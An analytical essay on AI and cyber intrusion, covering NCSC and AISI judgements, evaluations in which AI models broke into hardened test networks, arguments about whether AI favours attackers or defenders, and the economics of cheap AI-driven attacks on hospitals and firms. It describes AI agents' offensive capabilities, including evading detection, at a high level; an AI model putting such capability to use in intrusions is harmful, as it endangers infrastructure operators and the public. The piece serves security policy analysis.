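NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026, extends the projections to 2028. The agency's annual review, from the same month, includes these judgements for that period:

- It is highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure.
- It is highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations.
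- AI is highly likely to make hostile operations larger and more efficient, but unlikely to change what attackers want.

In June, Horne had also warned that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

News reports made the ransomware judgement sound more certain than it was. "Highly likely" leaves a 10–20% chance that the attack will not happen, but The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) and AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) both left that chance out of their headlines.

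The judgement also sets a low bar, because an attack could count even if it failed or AI did only a minor part of the work. Google had already reported malware that used AI while running in November 2025. A hospital or power company therefore learns little from the forecast about how much damage to expect. States can also threaten infrastructure without any reported help from AI. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people, according to Constantin.

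Horne used less precise language when he presented the review on 3 November, warning of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The yardstick does not include "real prospect", so his listeners could not tell whether he meant 20% or 50%. He was clearer about the cause, which he said was attackers' new ability to find and exploit old vulnerabilities on a far larger scale, rather than new kinds of attack.

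The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on 1 December, the day AISI published its results. In the agency's post, Peter Haigh called the models' progress a "major step change" which, according to the post's summary, "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC has long said that basic security measures would stop most attacks, which implied that a well-run organisation was fairly safe. On Zero Energy, however, models defeated a network that experts had hardened. Basic measures still matter, but an organisation that has taken them can no longer assume that an AI agent would fail once inside.

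The response concerned what models can do, so it does not mean that criminals had begun to break into hardened networks. It came only four weeks after the annual review, and AISI did not start testing GPT-6.2 Astra until a week after that review. The NCSC is therefore likely to revise some of its judgements to 2028 well before then.

### The Five Eyes statement and other experts

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned about this pace in June 2026. Martin reported that the allies wrote of AI's effect on attack and defence, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also warned that assumptions about risk could become outdated within months.

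The evidence for the first of those statements was initially mixed. Over the summer, the change was visible in the record number of fixes but not yet in break-ins. The warning about outdated assumptions has stronger support. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems could not finish long attacks without help, but in April AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. RAND declared its trial out of date a month after publishing it.

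GCHQ belongs to the alliance, so the alliance's warning does not independently confirm the NCSC's view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more independent, since outside researchers wrote it from published evidence. The report said it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Axios reported that security experts expected fully autonomous attacks within 12 to 18 months, which seems a bolder forecast than the NCSC's of May 2025. But the experts were not necessarily predicting advanced attacks, so both forecasts could be right.

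Martin also reported similar warnings from officials outside Western intelligence agencies: the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and China's top intelligence official. Their interests differ so much that they are unlikely to be repeating one another's publicity. But they might be worried about different things, and Martin noted that it was still unclear what the predicted "fundamental transformation" would be.

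A model that finds vulnerabilities is useful to both software developers and attackers, as NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* points out. Which side gains more depends on what each can do with a vulnerability after a model finds it.

### Why AI might favour attackers

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon argued that attackers have the advantage. He based this on the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

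An attacker's agent can usually tell whether an exploit worked, so it can try, fail and adjust without asking anyone. A defender's agent often has no such clear signal, because a network that shows no sign of attack may still contain an undetected intruder.

Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender's agent works on systems that people are using. A faulty fix could cut off remote access for the whole staff, and a badly chosen firewall rule could stop part of the business from working. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Martin quotes him as writing that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

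Faster AI does little for defenders if people have to approve every action. If an agent needs five minutes to work out a response and a manager needs two hours to approve it, a model ten times as fast would cut the total from 125 minutes to about 120. An attacker using the same model without waiting for approval would finish in a tenth of the time.

Horne's argument about old technology supports the same conclusion. He says that British organisations "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades by delaying upgrades and running systems that their makers no longer supported. Some of this technology controls physical equipment, such as power switches, dams and refrigeration. Horne cites recent attacks on refrigeration in French supermarkets as a sign of how easily attackers can exploit such systems. An owner may be unable to install a fix without stopping the equipment, and there may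 be no fix if the maker has abandoned the product.

The best reply to Chismon is that defenders own the network. His own agency sees this as a structural advantage, which includes the power to monitor the network and to "define acceptable behaviour". An attacker's agent gets feedback on whether its exploit worked but not on whether anyone noticed. Defenders can take advantage of this by setting decoys or by blocking any action that staff never need to take. Irregular's tests offer some support, since evading detection was the only skill on which GPT-6 Astra did no better than earlier models.

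Chismon's argument also applies mainly to actions that change a live system. A company can have AI search its code for flaws, or test a fix on a copy of its network, without putting customers at risk. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising threat intelligence. He proposes judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those standards, an agent could reasonably lock one office worker's account for ten minutes without permission, but it should not disconnect a hospital. The NCSC's plans for Cyber Shield depend on increasing the range of actions agents can take safely, which Chismon calls an unsolved problem.

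### Why AI might favour defenders

OpenAI argues that there is a "defender's window" in which defenders can use the strongest models to repair their systems before most attackers have equally good ones.

How long this advantage lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. If the gap is six months, a defender who finds a flaw with today's best model has about six months to get the fix installed before many more people can find the flaw. An organisation that installs fixes in one month is then safe from that flaw, while one that takes nine months is exposed for three. When a better model comes out, the same process starts again for the flaws that only the new model can find, and slow organisations are exposed again. So there may be no single date on which the advantage ends. Organisations that install fixes within the gap keep their advantage for as long as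 the gap lasts.

Defenders can also show a model their own code, which attackers often cannot see, so the same model may be more useful to a program's owner than to an attacker. The British government has tried this on its own networks. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot, and officials expanded it to live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical, according to Martin.

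Chismon's argument is a strong reply. Finding hundreds of potential issues is the technical part of the job, but staff still have to confirm them, decide which matter most and fix them without interrupting public services. Attackers can also read open-source code, so the owners of that software don't have private access to it.

Defenders' greatest advantage may be that one repair can protect everyone who uses a program. Suppose new code adds ten exploitable flaws to a program every month, and its maintainers find and fix 5% of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 200, because 5% of 200 is ten. If AI lets the maintainers fix 50% a month, the number falls towards 20. Attackers then have far fewer flaws to find, however capable their models are.

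This benefit would disappear if AI led programmers to write ten times as much code of the same quality. The program would then gain 100 flaws a month, and the total would settle at 200 again. The strongest objection to the whole argument is that slow installation favours attackers. Even a perfect repair does not protect machines that never receive it, and many of those vulnerable to the PHP flaws may never receive one.

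Both sides are therefore right about some organisations. A software company that updates its products automatically can gain a great deal from AI, while a factory with a 20-year-old control system may only become easier to attack.

### When an attack is worth its cost

The cost of an attack can matter as much as its chance of success. A criminal who wants money should attack when

p × G > C

Here p is the chance of success, G is what the criminal gains from a success and C is the cost of an attempt. In a hypothetical example, a target would yield $50,000 and an attempt has a 2% chance of success, so an attempt brings in $1,000 on average. A sensible criminal would leave the target alone if each attempt cost $5,000. If the cost fell to $200, an attempt would make an average profit of $800, even though the target's defences and the attacker's chance of success had not changed.

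AI could in this way expose organisations that never had good security. Many were safe only because attacking them was not worth a skilled person's time. A price of $200 is now plausible, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168.

However, attackers have expenses besides computing. The criminal may have to choose victims, buy stolen passwords, negotiate a ransom and launder the money. If people's work on each attempt costs $1,000, the attack in this example cannot make a profit even if the AI is free. The calculation also applies poorly to states, which may attack a power grid or a government ministry for reasons other than money.

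Defenders can make attacks unprofitable by making success less likely. If an attempt costs $200 and a success brings in $50,000, the attacker loses money on average once the chance of success falls below 0.4%. If faster fixes and better monitoring, for example, cut that chance from 2% to 0.2%, an attempt would bring in an average of $100, half its cost.

Those measures may not be worth their cost to the target. Suppose a small hospital would lose $1 million from a successful attack, mostly through cancelled treatment and repairs, and that criminals try five times a year with a 2% chance of success each time. Its expected loss is 5 × 2% × $1 million, or $100,000 a year, and the measures would save about $90,000 of that. They are not worth buying if they require specialists who cost $150,000 a year, but they are if AI reduces the price to $15,000. AI can therefore leave the hospital worse off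 at first, by making attacks cheaper, and protect it later, once defence becomes cheaper too.

### Small hospitals and large firms

Suppose a large firm has defences ten times as good as the hospital's, but a criminal could extort $5 million from it.

| | Small hospital | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 0.2% |
| Criminal's gain from a success | $50,000 | $5 million |
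| Average value of an attempt | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Worth attacking at $5,000? | No | Yes |
| Worth attacking at $200? | Yes | Yes |
| Value of an attempt after measures that cut success by 90% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Still worth attacking at $200? | No | Yes |

The large firm was already worth attacking when an attempt cost $5,000, so it probably has a security team. Cheap attacks bring it more attempts, and they make the hospital worth attacking for the first time. The firm cannot easily make itself unprofitable to attack, because the attackers' success rate would have to fall below 0.004%, so it has to detect intruders early and limit the damage they do. With billions in revenue, it can afford a night shift of analysts, while a small hospital may have nobody to read an alert overnight.

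Protecting some hospitals may not discourage attacks on the rest. If attackers cannot tell which hospitals have taken the measures, they will consider the average chance of success. With half of hospitals protected, that average is 1.1%, so an attempt that costs $200 is worth $550 and remains profitable. About 89% of hospitals would have to be protected before such attacks became unprofitable. Even then, if agents can cheaply scan for weak targets first, attackers could pick out the remaining 11%.

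In May 2025, the NCSC judged it almost certain that a "digital divide" would open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

Software makers could narrow the divide at much lower cost than thousands of hospitals could, because fixing a flaw once, before a product ships, protects every buyer, including those with no security staff. But the makers do not pay for most of the damage when their products fail. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but lacked enough commercial incentive to do so. Martin reported that the British government now plans to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches that insecure products cause. Liability would give the companies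 a financial reason to find flaws before attackers do.
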